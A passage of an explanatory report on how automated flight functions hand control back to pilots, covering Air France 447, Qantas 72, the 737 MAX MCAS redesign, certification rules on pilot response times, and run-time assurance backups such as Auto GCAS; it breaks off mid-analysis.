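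Whether the pilot's first response helped or harmed probably mattered more. When the nose of Qantas 72 dropped, the natural response was to pull back, and this worked as soon as the computers allowed it. On Air France 447, pulling back turned a temporary loss of airspeed data into a stall. This fits the light-aircraft experiments, in which pilots did much better when their first response to a failure helped them recover.

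Either crew might have done differently in the other's situation, so the different outcomes do not show that the Qantas crew was better. The Qantas crew was flying in daylight and clear weather, with the captain at the controls and one set of main instruments working properly. The Air France co-pilots were in cloud at night, and for a time no airspeed display was reliable.

When MCAS latches off after a vane failure, the handover is less abrupt than in any of these cases because no autopilot suddenly disconnects. But the crew may face misleading warnings and airspeeds much like those on Air France 447 and Qantas 72.

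### The flights that did not become accidents

Accident reports don't cover handovers that went well, or successful responses to ground-proximity warnings. Four accidents, three of them fatal, therefore cannot show how often handovers fail.

The BEA provides a partial correction. It studied 13 other flights on which an A330 or its four-engine sister, the A340, lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The results were very different from those on Air France 447:

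- The autopilot disconnected on all 13 flights, and all the crews later regained the use of it.
- All the aircraft stayed within their safe range of speed and angle of attack.
- Altitude varied by only about 1,000 feet, apart from deliberate descents on five flights.
- The stall warning sounded on nine flights, in most cases because of turbulence and not a pilot's input.

These 13 successes do not prove that the handover was safe. Even if one in five such events ended in a crash, 13 in a row would end safely about 5% of the time. The sample was also biased towards survival, because the BEA included only flights for which it had a crew report. Adding Air France 447 would not give a reliable rate (one crash in 14 events), because that crash prompted the study. The BEA also knew of several other events but did not have enough information about them.

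The successful flights also showed signs of danger, which a count of accidents would miss. None of the 13 crews appears to have followed the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and four did not correctly identify the problem. On seven flights the crew re-engaged an autopilot during the event. In two of these cases, the computers had accepted two wrong airspeeds because they agreed with each other. A reset condition that depends on the failed sensors has the same weakness.

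A Brazilian flight came closer to disaster in November 2003, when ice blocked at least two of the probes on a TAM A330 at about 36,000 feet. Both pilots pulled up when the autopilot disconnected, and the stall warning sounded several times. They then pushed the nose down hard. The forces on the aircraft varied between 1.96 g and minus 0.26 g, enough to lift unsecured people and objects off the floor. The aircraft's altitude changed by less than 600 feet, so a record of altitude alone would greatly understate how severe the event was.

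The other accidents also have a background of less serious events. The Sriwijaya aircraft's maintenance logs recorded 65 autothrottle problems from 2013 onwards. Pilots evidently coped with most or all of them, but the total does not show how many produced uneven thrust or required a sudden handover.

The ATSB knew of three occasions in more than 128 million hours of operation when this model of air data unit had produced the same pattern of false data. Only one led to a pitch-down. Because that was the only known pitch-down of its kind in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, the ATSB judged the design flaw to be within the permitted rate for a hazardous failure.

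Safe outcomes can also make people overconfident. Before Air France 447, the airline, Airbus and the authorities knew that ice crystals could block the probes. They worked on better probes but thought a written procedure controlled the remaining risk, because none of the known events had taken an aircraft far off its path. According to the BEA, they did not notice that crews were repeatedly not using the procedure.

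## How can a handover be designed for a surprised pilot?

The best way to design for a surprised pilot is to keep the aircraft controllable however long the crew takes to work out what has failed. The FAA adopted this principle before it let the 737 MAX fly again. After any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safe flight must not depend on how promptly the crew carries out a checklist for abnormal situations.

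The agency had at first taken nearly the opposite position. After Lion Air 610 crashed, it examined recorder data from Lion Air 043, which had landed safely with the same fault the evening before. It concluded that "an average crew with no prior awareness" could handle the failure using existing procedures, and its emergency directive of November 2018 relied on crews doing so. One safe landing was weak evidence for that conclusion, and four months after the directive, the crew of Ethiopian 302 used the cutout switches and still crashed.

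### What the principle requires

Suppose the stabilizer runs away at $r$ degrees per second. The pilot can hold a mistrim of $H$ degrees with the column, but has to keep $R$ degrees of that in reserve for manoeuvring. The pilot then has to stop the movement within

$$t = \frac{H - R}{r}$$

If $H$ is 5 degrees and $R$ is 1.5 degrees (both invented values), a stabilizer moving at the MCAS rate of 0.27 degrees per second gives a deadline of 13 seconds. The median pilot in Beringer and Harris's nose-down test took 16 seconds to cut the power. If the function stops by itself after 2.5 degrees, there is no deadline, because the mistrim never reaches the 3.5 degrees at which the pilot runs out of margin.

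The first requirement is therefore that the pilot can control the aircraft with the column alone, even when the function has left the stabilizer in the worst position it can. US rules allow a sustained column force of only 10 pounds, so a pilot holding more than that will eventually have to trim. But pilots are used to trimming away a heavy force, whereas recognizing a runaway and finding the cutout switches are not part of ordinary flying.

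The function or autopilot must also not pass on a mistrim that the pilot cannot feel until the handover, as the autopilot did when it disconnected on American Eagle 4184. The crew needs an alert that identifies what has stopped, because they may have to fly differently for the rest of the flight. The alert must not require urgent action, because that would again give them a deadline.

The principle still leaves a lot to the pilot, who has to fly the aircraft throughout. It also covers only "foreseeable" failures and depends on analyzing them correctly. Boeing foresaw repeated false activations of the original MCAS but misjudged how bad they would be.

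### How far the redesigned MAX meets it

The FAA searched Boeing's new safety analysis for failures that relied on the pilots' reaction time. It concluded that no failure of the Speed Trim System, which includes MCAS, now requires immediate action or exceptional skill. The vane comparison and the maximum command limit both disable MCAS without the crew's help, and the alert that follows requires no urgent action.

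The handover of MCAS itself therefore meets the requirements fairly well, but the other effects of the failure are harder on the crew. In the 2020 software, a false high reading from one vane still sets off one pilot's stick shaker, possibly until landing, and makes the airspeeds and altitudes on the two sides disagree. The FAA names excessive workload as one of several causes of both accidents. It argues that the repeated trim was by far the largest part of that workload and the only effect that prevented the crews from continuing safely. It rates the remaining effects as a major failure.

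That rating is supported by simulator tests by FAA and Boeing pilots, the tests with four airline crews, and the record of similar failures on the 737 NG. The airline crews flew realistic flights without being told to take particular actions, and Boeing chose failures that were hard to detect and manage. The NG record is probably the most informative, because it comes from airline pilots who were not expecting a failure, in aircraft that could give the same false warnings but had no MCAS. But the FAA does not say how many such failures the record includes.

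The agency also had to check what happens when pilots lose the electric trim, because the cutout switches remain the last defence against a runaway from any source. Test pilots turned the trim wheels by hand in flight, and the agency concluded that even after the worst failures in the safety analysis, pilots could trim well enough by hand to continue and land.

### Silencing a false stall warning

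A stick shaker that runs for an hour and a half, as it did on Lion Air 043, distracts even a crew that knows the warning is false. Foreign regulators suggested adding a step to the unreliable-airspeed checklist that would let pilots pull the circuit breaker powering the faulty stick shaker. The FAA agreed that silencing it was desirable, but had six of its pilots try the procedure in two simulators, where they flew 42 test cases in 15.5 hours.

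All the pilots eventually pulled the correct circuit breaker, but none did so while staying properly strapped in and without being distracted too much from flying. One had to leave his seat and took a long time to find it. In one case the FAA considered, pulling a neighbouring breaker by mistake also silenced the stick shaker but caused other problems that were hard to recognize immediately. The pilots were between 5 feet 6 inches and 6 feet 6 inches tall, but the rule on reaching cockpit controls covers pilots as short as 5 feet 2 inches, who would probably have found the breaker even harder to reach.

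These are good reasons to reject the circuit breaker, but they do not show that pilots can do without a way to silence the warning. FAA guidance requires a way to suppress a false alert that interferes with the crew's ability to fly safely. The agency concluded that none was necessary for a false stick shaker because it rated that failure as major. A hazardous rating would have led to the opposite conclusion. The Technical Advisory Board, which reviewed the question separately, found no objective evidence for a hazardous rating. However, few airline crews had flown the failure, so this finding is weaker than evidence against that rating.

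Congress later required a way to shut off these warnings, and Boeing has added a switch, which should be easier to identify than one circuit breaker among many. But silencing a stall warning is safe only if the pilot knows it is false, so the switch will be most useful together with the synthetic sensor's message about which vane has failed.

### Checklists that lead to the same place

Boeing revised or added eight procedures in the flight manual, and most of the messages that one bad vane can cause now lead to the same checklist. According to the FAA, they now work like this:

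| Checklist | What it does now |
|---|---|
| AOA DISAGREE | Sends the crew to Airspeed Unreliable |
| IAS DISAGREE (the two airspeeds differ) | Sends the crew to Airspeed Unreliable |
| ALT DISAGREE (the two altitudes differ) | Sends the crew to Airspeed Unreliable if the airspeeds also disagree |
| Airspeed Unreliable | Lets the crew find a reliable airspeed without looking up tables of pitch and engine power |
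| SPEED TRIM FAIL | Explains that the system will not trim for changes of speed for the rest of the flight |
| Runaway Stabilizer | Adds steps to control speed and relieve column force, which pilots perform from memory |
| Stabilizer Trim Inoperative | Emphasizes how to trim by hand, and that flying more slowly makes this easier |
| STAB OUT OF TRIM | Tells the crew not to take off if the light is on |

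The first three rows simplify the crew's choice, because a crew with Lion Air 610's fault today can start from whichever message they notice first and reach the same procedure. The Technical Advisory Board also wanted to put all three names in the title of one checklist, as Boeing does on the 747. It dropped the request after concluding that trained pilots could manage the separate versions. It also warned that pilots could become confused if airlines and national authorities rewrote the checklists in their own ways.

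The runaway procedure now covers the high engine power and the mistrim, both of which the Ethiopian crew left uncorrected. In its memory steps, pilots control pitch with the column and airspeed with the thrust levers, and use the electric trim to reduce the force on the column.

A better procedure helps only if the crew recognizes the failure and remembers the steps. The redesign is a greater improvement than the new wording because it reduces the need for the procedure.

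Boeing also changed the display to keep the AOA DISAGREE message visible until landing, so that a busy crew does not miss it. The old display could blank the message below 400 feet.

### An autopilot that lets go earlier

Boeing used the same software update to make a change to the autopilot that was unrelated to the accidents. In some modes, such as holding an altitude or following a glideslope to the runway, the 737's autopilot does not prevent the aircraft from flying too slowly, because the autothrottle normally does that. In the old software, if the speed kept falling, the autopilot kept following its path even below the speed at which the stick shaker starts, raising the nose to do so. The pilot could therefore take over an aircraft that was already very slow and still pitching up.

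In these modes, the new autopilot disconnects and the flight director bars disappear one second after the stick shaker starts. The pilots normally cannot re-engage the autopilot until the speed rises to the top of the amber band, the low-speed caution range on the airspeed display. They can re-engage it sooner by selecting a mode that protects the speed.

The 737 MAX's flight director now avoids two problems that made earlier handovers dangerous. On Air France 447, the flight director bars indicated nose-up when the pilots needed to lower the nose. The MAX now hides the bars during the recovery. If the autopilot was holding an altitude, the bars return in a different mode, so they no longer guide the pilot to hold that altitude regardless of speed.

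The other problem is hidden mistrim. An autopilot that holds the nose up as the aircraft slows also trims the stabilizer nose-up, and the pilot has to push against that trim when the autopilot disconnects. With the flaps out, the new software stops nose-up trimming earlier, at 3 knots below the amber-band speed, and in simulator tests this made the aircraft's pitch easier to manage after the disconnection. Boeing did not change the software for flight with the flaps up, because MCAS activates in that configuration when the autopilot disconnects. A pilot whose MCAS has latched off would not have that help.

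The new disconnection does not apply in the flare (the last moments before touchdown) or when two autopilot channels are flying together. The FAA's reasons for the second exception include that the phase is short, pilots are already very alert, and they need the guidance in poor visibility.

An earlier disconnection is better if the aircraft really is slow, because the pilot gets it back with more speed and less trim to undo. But if a broken vane has set off the stick shaker, the same rule could disconnect the autopilot and remove the steering bars while one airspeed display is also wrong. FAA-required training includes a false high angle of attack after takeoff and especially emphasizes the disappearing bars, so the agency evidently expects crews to face this combination. The aircraft would be in trim and flying normally, but so was Air France 447 at the start. The safety of the handover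 then depends on the crew holding a sensible pitch and power setting until they find a display they can trust.

### Should a lost function announce itself loudly?

An argument for making the alert prominent is that pilots cannot allow for a loss they do not know about, such as the silent loss of automatic trim on Qantas 72. But a quieter alert would compete less for the attention of a crew that may already have a stick shaker and two or three messages to deal with.

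Under guidance the FAA issued in August 2024, alerts should be "timely, obvious, clear, and unambiguous", and designs should alert the crew to anything that calls for action or precautions, even if the aircraft flies almost as well as before. But designers may hold an alert back in phases such as takeoff, when knowing about the failure could do more harm than not knowing. They should also consider the effect of alerts that come on when nothing is wrong.

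The MAX does not alert the pilots to a dead sensor until the checks before descent, because MCAS keeps working. But if a vane disagreement latches MCAS off, the Master Caution lights come on.

The Master Caution's main weakness is its timing. With a fault like Lion Air 610's, it would come on soon after the flaps retract, when the crew would already have been dealing with the stick shaker for two minutes. The aircraft is safe without MCAS, so little would be lost if the software delayed the caution until the situation was calmer.

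When the maximum command limit latches MCAS off, the stabilizer may be well out of trim. The pilots need to know that immediately, yet they see the same three lights as for a vane disagreement and would have to tell the two cases apart by the force on the column. A separate message would be clearer, although the FAA expects the limit never to operate, and each extra message makes the whole set harder to learn.

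Alerts should generally show the cause of a failure more prominently than its consequences. "The left vane is wrong" explains the stick shaker, the airspeed and the loss of MCAS, whereas SPEED TRIM FAIL explains none of the other symptoms.

### What training can add

The FAA based its training requirements on two sets of simulator trials. In the first, a board of specialists compared the 737 NG with the MAX. Its members flew approaches to a stall at low, middle and high altitudes, recoveries from steep banks with the nose too high or too low, and escapes from wind shear and terrain. They flew the MAX with MCAS working and with it failed. The board found no difference in handling between the two aircraft in either condition, and provisionally decided that pilots needed ground lessons on MCAS, with regular refreshers, but no simulator sessions.

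Boeing then modified the software several more times, and the FAA ran a second evaluation in September 2020 with the authorities of Brazil, Canada and the European Union. Airline crews from all four places took part, at London's Gatwick Airport. The authorities concluded that pilots did need simulator training. Each pilot had to practise:

- an MCAS activation during an actual or impending stall, and the recovery
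- a runaway stabilizer that requires trimming by hand, including the technique in which both pilots turn the wheels
- a false high angle of attack during takeoff that makes the airspeed unreliable.

The crews completed all the scheduled tasks, which shows that the training was workable but not that it helps a surprised pilot. The FAA describes no comparison with untrained crews and no test on a failure that the training had left out. Its first trials provide even less evidence about surprise, because they measured how the aircraft handled during planned manoeuvres.

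The light-aircraft studies and NASA's 2013 study of airline pilots both suggest that practice helps mainly with the failure practised. A MAX pilot who has felt a false stick shaker on takeoff should therefore recognize that failure more easily, but there is much less reason to expect them to do better with a fault that the syllabus doesn't include.

To test this convincingly, researchers would train one group of crews on varied and unannounced failures and another on a fixed list, then give both groups a failure that neither had seen. If half the crews in one group and three quarters in the other handled the new failure correctly, they would need about 58 crews per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

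Skill also fades, and a pilot might face a broken vane many years after practising for one. The Technical Advisory Board described the simulator session as a one-time requirement, which Boeing had proposed partly because the MAX had been out of service for more than a year. Training is useful, but a design that depended on it would also depend on the pilot remembering it.

### How the rules treat the pilot as a safeguard

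When a manufacturer assumes that the pilots will correct a failure, the pilots become part of the safety system, like a monitor or a backup computer. Engineers would not count on a monitor without testing it. The NTSB worried in 2019 that the process which had accepted Boeing's assumptions about pilots was still in use for other aircraft. In September of that year, the NTSB (2019) sent the FAA seven recommendations. Four of the seven come in pairs that ask the agency first to develop something and then to require it:

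| Recommendation | What has followed |
|---|---|
| Make Boeing reassess the 737 MAX, considering every alert that could accompany a failure | The FAA reviewed the hazard ratings, alerts and crew workload before the aircraft returned |
| Make other manufacturers do the same for their airliners | The FAA was still planning this in November 2020 |
| Tell foreign regulators about the reassessment of other airliners | The FAA included this in the same plan |
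| Develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots, then put them into the rules | A law in 2020, FAA guidance in 2024 and voluntary industry guidance, but no standard way to establish response times |
| Set standards for systems that diagnose failures and tell pilots what matters most, then require such systems | In 2020 the FAA said it would consider this when planning research and rule changes |

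The recommendations have thus had most effect on the MAX itself. For other aircraft, progress has been slower and less complete.

The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* recounts that several inquiries raised concerns about how manufacturers assumed pilots would react in emergencies. The US Congress then passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Among its provisions on response times, one requires the FAA to write rules under which a company that makes a significant change to an existing airliner must analyse the change's effects on the whole aircraft, using realistic response times. Another gave the FAA a year to change its policies so that manufacturers test new airliners with pilots of varying experience from the airlines expected to fly them.

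The third provision, the strongest, forbids the FAA from certifying a new or amended airliner design unless the manufacturer has used realistic response times, based on tests or analysis and on what human factors experts generally accept. According to the text in the General Aviation Manufacturers Association's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), this ban starts only after the FAA has issued regulations that follow from an expert review. The law also lets the agency decide which regulations are necessary, so on that wording the ban would never start if the FAA decided that none were.

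A committee urged the FAA to analyse human factors systematically for every safety-critical function that a design change affects, and to test combinations of failures against the skills crews can be expected to have. The FAA (2022) replied that it would evaluate its existing rules, policies and industry standards.

In August 2024 the FAA changed the underlying regulation with *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which standardizes how manufacturers analyse failures of flight controls, engines and other systems. AIN (2024) reported that the rule includes suggestions from several manufacturers and trade groups and applies to companies seeking certification for a design. It therefore does not by itself require anyone to reassess airliners already in service.

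The new guidance, published three days later, is more demanding about pilots. If an analysis relies on the crew to act, the FAA now expects the manufacturer to establish three things:

- The system really gives the indication, in all the conditions where the failure could occur.
- The crew will recognize it.
- The crew can reasonably be expected to act correctly and in time.

If the crew might not respond as expected in the time available, the manufacturer has to consider the consequences and decide whether to change the task, the system or both. Boeing would have had trouble establishing whether pilots would recognize a failure of the original MCAS and how quickly they would respond, because it had tested them without the false alerts.

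However, the guidance counts the pilot's correction either fully or not at all. It says that calculating the probability of a crew error is "not currently considered feasible". If specialists judge that pilots will recognize the failure and that the task is not too much work, the manufacturer may assume that pilots will make the correction. The analysis then treats a pilot who would fail once in a thousand times as one who never fails. Estimating how often crews would finish too late, as Sherry and Bashatah propose, would avoid this. The FAA is right that such estimates are uncertain, but assuming that pilots never fail is less cautious than using an uncertain estimate.

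### What the industry has produced

The most detailed work has come from manufacturers. GAMA's working group, made up of human factors experts from aircraft and avionics companies, read 12 documents about the MAX and made 15 recommendations. It accepted that manufacturers seemed to have used the delay meant for test flights as an assumption about how quickly airline pilots respond. The group wanted the industry to develop a method for demonstrating realistic response times, using representative pilots in a realistic setting and allowing for surprise.

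That method has not yet appeared. GAMA's list of the group's publications, which runs to December 2025, contains four reports, none about measuring response times, and mentions further work under way. The closest is GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), which describes how to identify the errors a crew might make and judge how serious they would be. Predicting that a pilot might misread an alert is useful, but it does not establish how long the pilot needs to respond.

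GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) considers who should take part in the tests, dividing pilots into those who work for manufacturers, airlines and regulators. It concludes that pilots from several customer airlines are generally the closest match to the people who will fly the aircraft. They also know the routes, procedures and working conditions in which a failure would occur. Manufacturers' test pilots are still needed early on because they are usually the only people qualified to fly an experimental aircraft.

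The report recommends using representative pilots as early as practical, before design changes become expensive. This would have helped with MCAS, whose hazard rating was based on tests by a few pilots who were expecting a failure. But the guidance is voluntary, and the group admits that a representative set of pilots is costly and hard to assemble. A programme that is late or over budget would use one only if regulators insisted.

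### Where the parties disagree

Boeing and the pilots' unions disagreed most sharply about what anyone could reasonably expect of the two accident crews. *Safety board*, a 2019 Associated Press report by Koenig and Krisher, described Boeing's position that the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a long-standing procedure. Dennis Tajer, a spokesman for the American Airlines pilots' union, told the NZ Herald that Boeing had "completely discounted the human factor component", including startle and the "tsunami of alerts". The evidence supports the union more clearly on the alerts than on startle.

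There is also a dispute about how much help the aircraft should give the crew in understanding a failure. The NTSB wants systems that diagnose the failure and tell the crew what to do first. Claims Journal (2019) pointed out that newer airliners such as the Airbus A350 and Boeing 787 have computerized systems and automated checklists for emergencies, but that these might be difficult to add to the 737 because of its older technology. Manufacturers object to how alerting rules are applied. In a 2020 report, GAMA's group argued that regulators interpret the rules inconsistently, which forces companies to make expensive design changes that do not improve safety. The two positions are compatible in principle, since the NTSB is asking for clearer information and not simply more alerts. In practice, a rule requiring diagnostic systems would cost the most on older designs, whose crews now have the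 least help.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review wanted the FAA to set new figures for pilot response times based on scientific studies. The manufacturers would keep the standard figures, as long as each company checks them against the failure in question. Their approach makes some sense, because no single number can fit both a sudden roll and a slow trim runaway, but it lets the company that benefits from a short response time design the test that justifies it. An NTSB official quoted by Claims Journal suggested drawing the test crews at random from a worldwide pool of pilots as a safeguard.

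## Could something other than the pilot take over?

Some aircraft already pass control to something other than the pilot. In certain light aircraft, the autopilot engages by itself if the aircraft keeps straying outside safe limits. In some fighter jets, an automatic system takes the controls for a few seconds to keep the jet from hitting the ground. Engineers are also flight-testing backup controllers that can replace a more complex one, such as a neural network, when it does not work as intended. Whether any of these is better than handing control to the pilot depends mostly on what has gone wrong.

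### Escalation to the autopilot

Garmin, which makes electronics for light aircraft, sells a function called Electronic Stability and Protection (ESP). It works when the pilot is flying by hand more than 200 feet above the ground. If the aircraft banks or pitches too steeply, or flies too fast, the autopilot's motors push the controls to bring it back towards a normal attitude or speed. In a turn, the push starts at 45 degrees of bank, grows as the bank steepens, and stops when the bank is back to 30 degrees. The motors are weak enough for the pilot to overpower.

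According to Garmin's *GFC 600 Automatic Flight Control System (with Color Display) Pilot's Guide*, the autopilot engages and levels the aircraft if ESP is active for more than ten seconds of a 20-second interval. The ten seconds do not have to be consecutive. A voice announces "Engaging Autopilot".

AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, describes a demonstration with high engine power, uneven trim and nobody touching the controls. ESP rolled the aircraft back from 45 degrees of bank to 30 and raised the nose when the speed reached 185 knots. These corrections kept the aircraft within limits but did not return it to level flight. It circled, alternately climbing and descending, until the autopilot engaged after 20 seconds.

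Garmin's rule gives the automation more control after repeated interventions because the pilot may be incapacitated, as General Aviation News (2015) explained for a related Garmin system that waited 15 seconds. A self-limiting function reduces automatic control after repeated interventions because the automation may be wrong. During the first 20 seconds of Lion Air 610's last minute, MCAS trimmed nose-down for about 11 seconds. Under Garmin's rule, that would have been enough to give the automation more control while it was acting on a false reading.

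ESP could face a similar fault. Its optional low-speed protection pushes the nose down when the stall warning system detects an imminent stall. If that warning were false and stayed on, ESP would keep pushing, and after ten seconds the autopilot would engage. On some aircraft, the autopilot has its own low-speed protection that reacts to the same warning. The pilot could overpower the motors or switch ESP off by holding the disconnect button for five seconds. But pressing the autopilot key later switches ESP back on, so the pilot could accidentally restore the faulty function.

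Escalation also has to happen early, because ESP stops pushing and the autopilot cannot engage beyond 75 degrees of bank or 50 degrees of pitch. Neither would help an unconscious pilot whose aircraft had already passed those limits.

The same manual describes a better way to check whether the pilot is able to fly. On pressurized aircraft, an optional mode can start an emergency descent when the cabin loses pressure. It first shows a countdown of 10 to 60 seconds, and the pilot can block the descent for five minutes. If the cabin pressure is still too low then, the countdown starts again, in case the pilot has since lost consciousness.

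### Taking over for a few seconds

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) protects fighter pilots who have passed out or lost track of the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016, when a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

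The system predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, and compares that path with the terrain plus a safety buffer. Heading for the ground is not enough to trigger it, because fighters often do that on purpose. When the predicted path meets the buffer, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It stops as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain. According to AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, it gets its position from GPS and the shape of the ground from a digital database.

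Engineers based the timing on a 1995 study in which pilots flew at the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. They concluded that an automatic recovery does not interfere with an attentive pilot if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it would still work. The student's F-16 was losing more than 900 feet a second on average. At that rate, it would lose at least 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds.

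Preventing collisions was the third priority in the design of Auto GCAS, after doing no harm and not interfering. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, start one by hand, choose smaller buffers for low flying or turn the system off. It does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is too slow or its angle of attack is too high. It also does not act if equipment it depends on has failed, since a faulty navigation unit could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. Like the redesigned MCAS, it therefore leaves the flying to the pilot when it detects a fault in its data.

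One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Even a harmless false recovery could therefore result in deaths later.

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the totals at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, probably because it is more recent. Popular Science reported that two of the saves came in 2020, when F-16 pilots passed out over Nevada. AFRL says that flying into terrain causes 75% of F-16 fatalities and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these accidents.

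These figures come from the system's developers, and a count of saves leaves out failed and unnecessary recoveries. But the saves in which the pilot was unconscious are convincing evidence, because the pilot could not have recovered the aircraft.

A similar system might not have saved the two MAX flights, because an automatic pull-up that used only the elevator could not have countered the mistrim any better than the pilots could. The system would have had to act earlier or move the stabilizer as well.

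### A simpler controller in reserve

Auto GCAS is an example of run-time assurance, in which a monitor checks a controller during flight and overrides it with a backup when necessary. In an F-16 the controller is the pilot, but it can also be software too complex for engineers to verify fully in advance, such as a neural network. The backup is a much simpler controller that engineers can verify.

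The monitor has to intervene while the backup can still succeed. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a car driving towards a wall. If the car is a distance $d$ away, travelling at speed $v$, and can brake at a rate $a$, it can stop in time only if

$$v^2 \le 2ad$$

At 20 metres per second, with braking of 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 25 metres to stop. If the monitor takes half a second to react, the car needs 35 metres. If the car is only 30 metres from the wall when the monitor starts to react, it will hit the wall.

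The main aviation standard for such systems is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The first edition, from 2017, was for unmanned aircraft, and the current title no longer has that restriction. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain the thinking behind the revision, which some of them helped to write. Two of its requirements matter most here:

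- The monitor, the switch and the backup must meet the safety standard that the complex controller would otherwise have had to meet.
- Wherever the complex controller may operate, there must be a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the controller may not operate there.

Run-time assurance thus relies on proving that simpler parts are safe, rather than the complex controller. The complex controller can also be updated without certifying everything again. But like the MAX's cross-computer monitor, a run-time assurance monitor cannot catch a false sensor reading that it shares with the controller.

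One example in the standard is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. If it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, a verified recovery function replaces it. The pilot is the second backup and can disengage the autopilot or take the controls. This design still includes a handover to the pilot, but the pilot no longer has to catch the first failure.

### When to switch back

An unlatched backup returns control as soon as the aircraft is back within limits, while a latched one keeps control until a separate condition is met, such as a fixed time passing or a human deciding to end the intervention. Auto GCAS latches briefly, until the aircraft is on a path clear of the ground.

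An unlatched system can switch back and forth rapidly, which engineers call chatter. Hysteresis slows this cycle but does not end it. Suppose a faulty controller keeps rolling the aircraft to the left, and the backup takes over at 45 degrees of bank and returns control at 30, the angles ESP uses. If the aircraft rolls at 5 degrees per second in both directions, the backup will take over every six seconds, keeping the aircraft within limits but not correcting the fault.

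Latching ends the cycle but leaves the aircraft with the less capable backup controller, perhaps because of a false alarm. A compromise would be to let the suspect controller regain control a few times, then leave the backup in charge until landing. That would limit how often the suspect controller can return, whereas the MCAS limit applies to the protective function itself.

Another way to avoid chatter is to adjust the command instead of switching controllers. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) calls this filtering, because the monitor makes only small changes to keep the system within its limits. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025), which covers neural networks that control satellites, describes a common version that uses optimization, typically to find the safe command closest to the one the controller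 issued.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, use a simpler calculation that blends the pilot's command with the backup's:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}$$

$\lambda$ is 0 when the aircraft is far from any limit, and the pilot has full control. It rises as the aircraft approaches a limit, and at 1 the backup has full control. When $\lambda$ is 0.5, a pilot command of 7 g and a backup command of 1 g produce 4 g. A blend is not always safe, because if one command swerves left around an obstacle and the other swerves right, an equal blend goes straight ahead. The backup must therefore have full control by the time the aircraft reaches the edge of the region from which it can recover.

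### Flight tests in 2025 and 2026

Singletary and colleagues tested their system on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 that the US Air Force has modified for experiments. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the system kept the aircraft within all its limits on g-force, altitude and area, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. This is good evidence that the method can handle bad commands from a human, and it should treat commands from a neural network the same way. False sensor data would be a harder problem, and 14 scenarios are far too few to show the reliability an airliner needs.

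The same aircraft flew with an AI agent in April 2026. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026), the agent used live infrared data to intercept another aircraft 27 times in eight flights. A parallel experiment used an outside developer's agent to evaluate updated constraints meant to keep such agents within limits set by the operator. The Air Force reported the number of intercepts but not how well the constraints worked.

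AFRL (2026) announced in July 2026 that a neural network had controlled the orientation of a small satellite in orbit. The satellite also carried a watchdog to detect unfamiliar situations and a run-time assurance system, but both ran in "shadow mode", which let engineers see how each would have responded without letting either intervene. This is a sensible way to look for false alarms before giving a monitor any authority, though it cannot show whether an actual switch would go smoothly.

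Humans are still the backup in other tests. The US defence research agency DARPA (2026) reported that an AI agent was flying a modified F-16 under human supervision. According to The Debrief, the pilot on board can use a switch to change between the normal controls and the AI.

Those pilots' interventions could be useful data. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) describes a scale on which test pilots rate how serious a consequence they prevented and indicate whether they used an existing procedure or had to improvise. Evaluators then check whether each intervention was correct. Without that check, a pilot's mistaken takeover would count as a failure of the AI.

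### When the pilot no longer supervises

The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) divides automation into four categories. They apply to individual tasks and not to whole aircraft:

| Category | Can the automation perform the task? | Must the pilot supervise? | Can the pilot perform the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No, it only helps | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
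| Alternative | Yes | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes | No | No |

The FAA does not place particular products in these categories. The original MCAS was in effect supervised, because Boeing counted on pilots to correct the function's errors. But the first crews had not been told about MCAS, so they could hardly supervise it.

With alternative automation, the pilot can still take over but may be out of practice or doing something else when a fault occurs. The automation has to detect its own failure, alert the pilot and keep the aircraft safe in the meantime. A function that stops when it fails would be acceptable only if the aircraft would stay safe without it until the pilot was ready.

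Autonomous automation cannot hand control to a pilot or anyone else, so the FAA requires it to handle "all possible operational conditions". After a fault, the function must keep working, or another automatic system must take over. The last resort may be to end the flight. The German Aerospace Center's design for a low-flying cargo drone ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area, so that it does not fly over people. An aircraft with passengers needs a backup that can land it.

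### When an alternative is better than the pilot

Suppose emergencies occur at a rate $e$. The pilot fails to deal with one with probability $p$, and the automatic backup with probability $q$. The backup also takes over unnecessarily at a rate $f$, and each unnecessary takeover causes an accident with probability $h$. The backup is safer overall if

$$e(p - q) > fh$$

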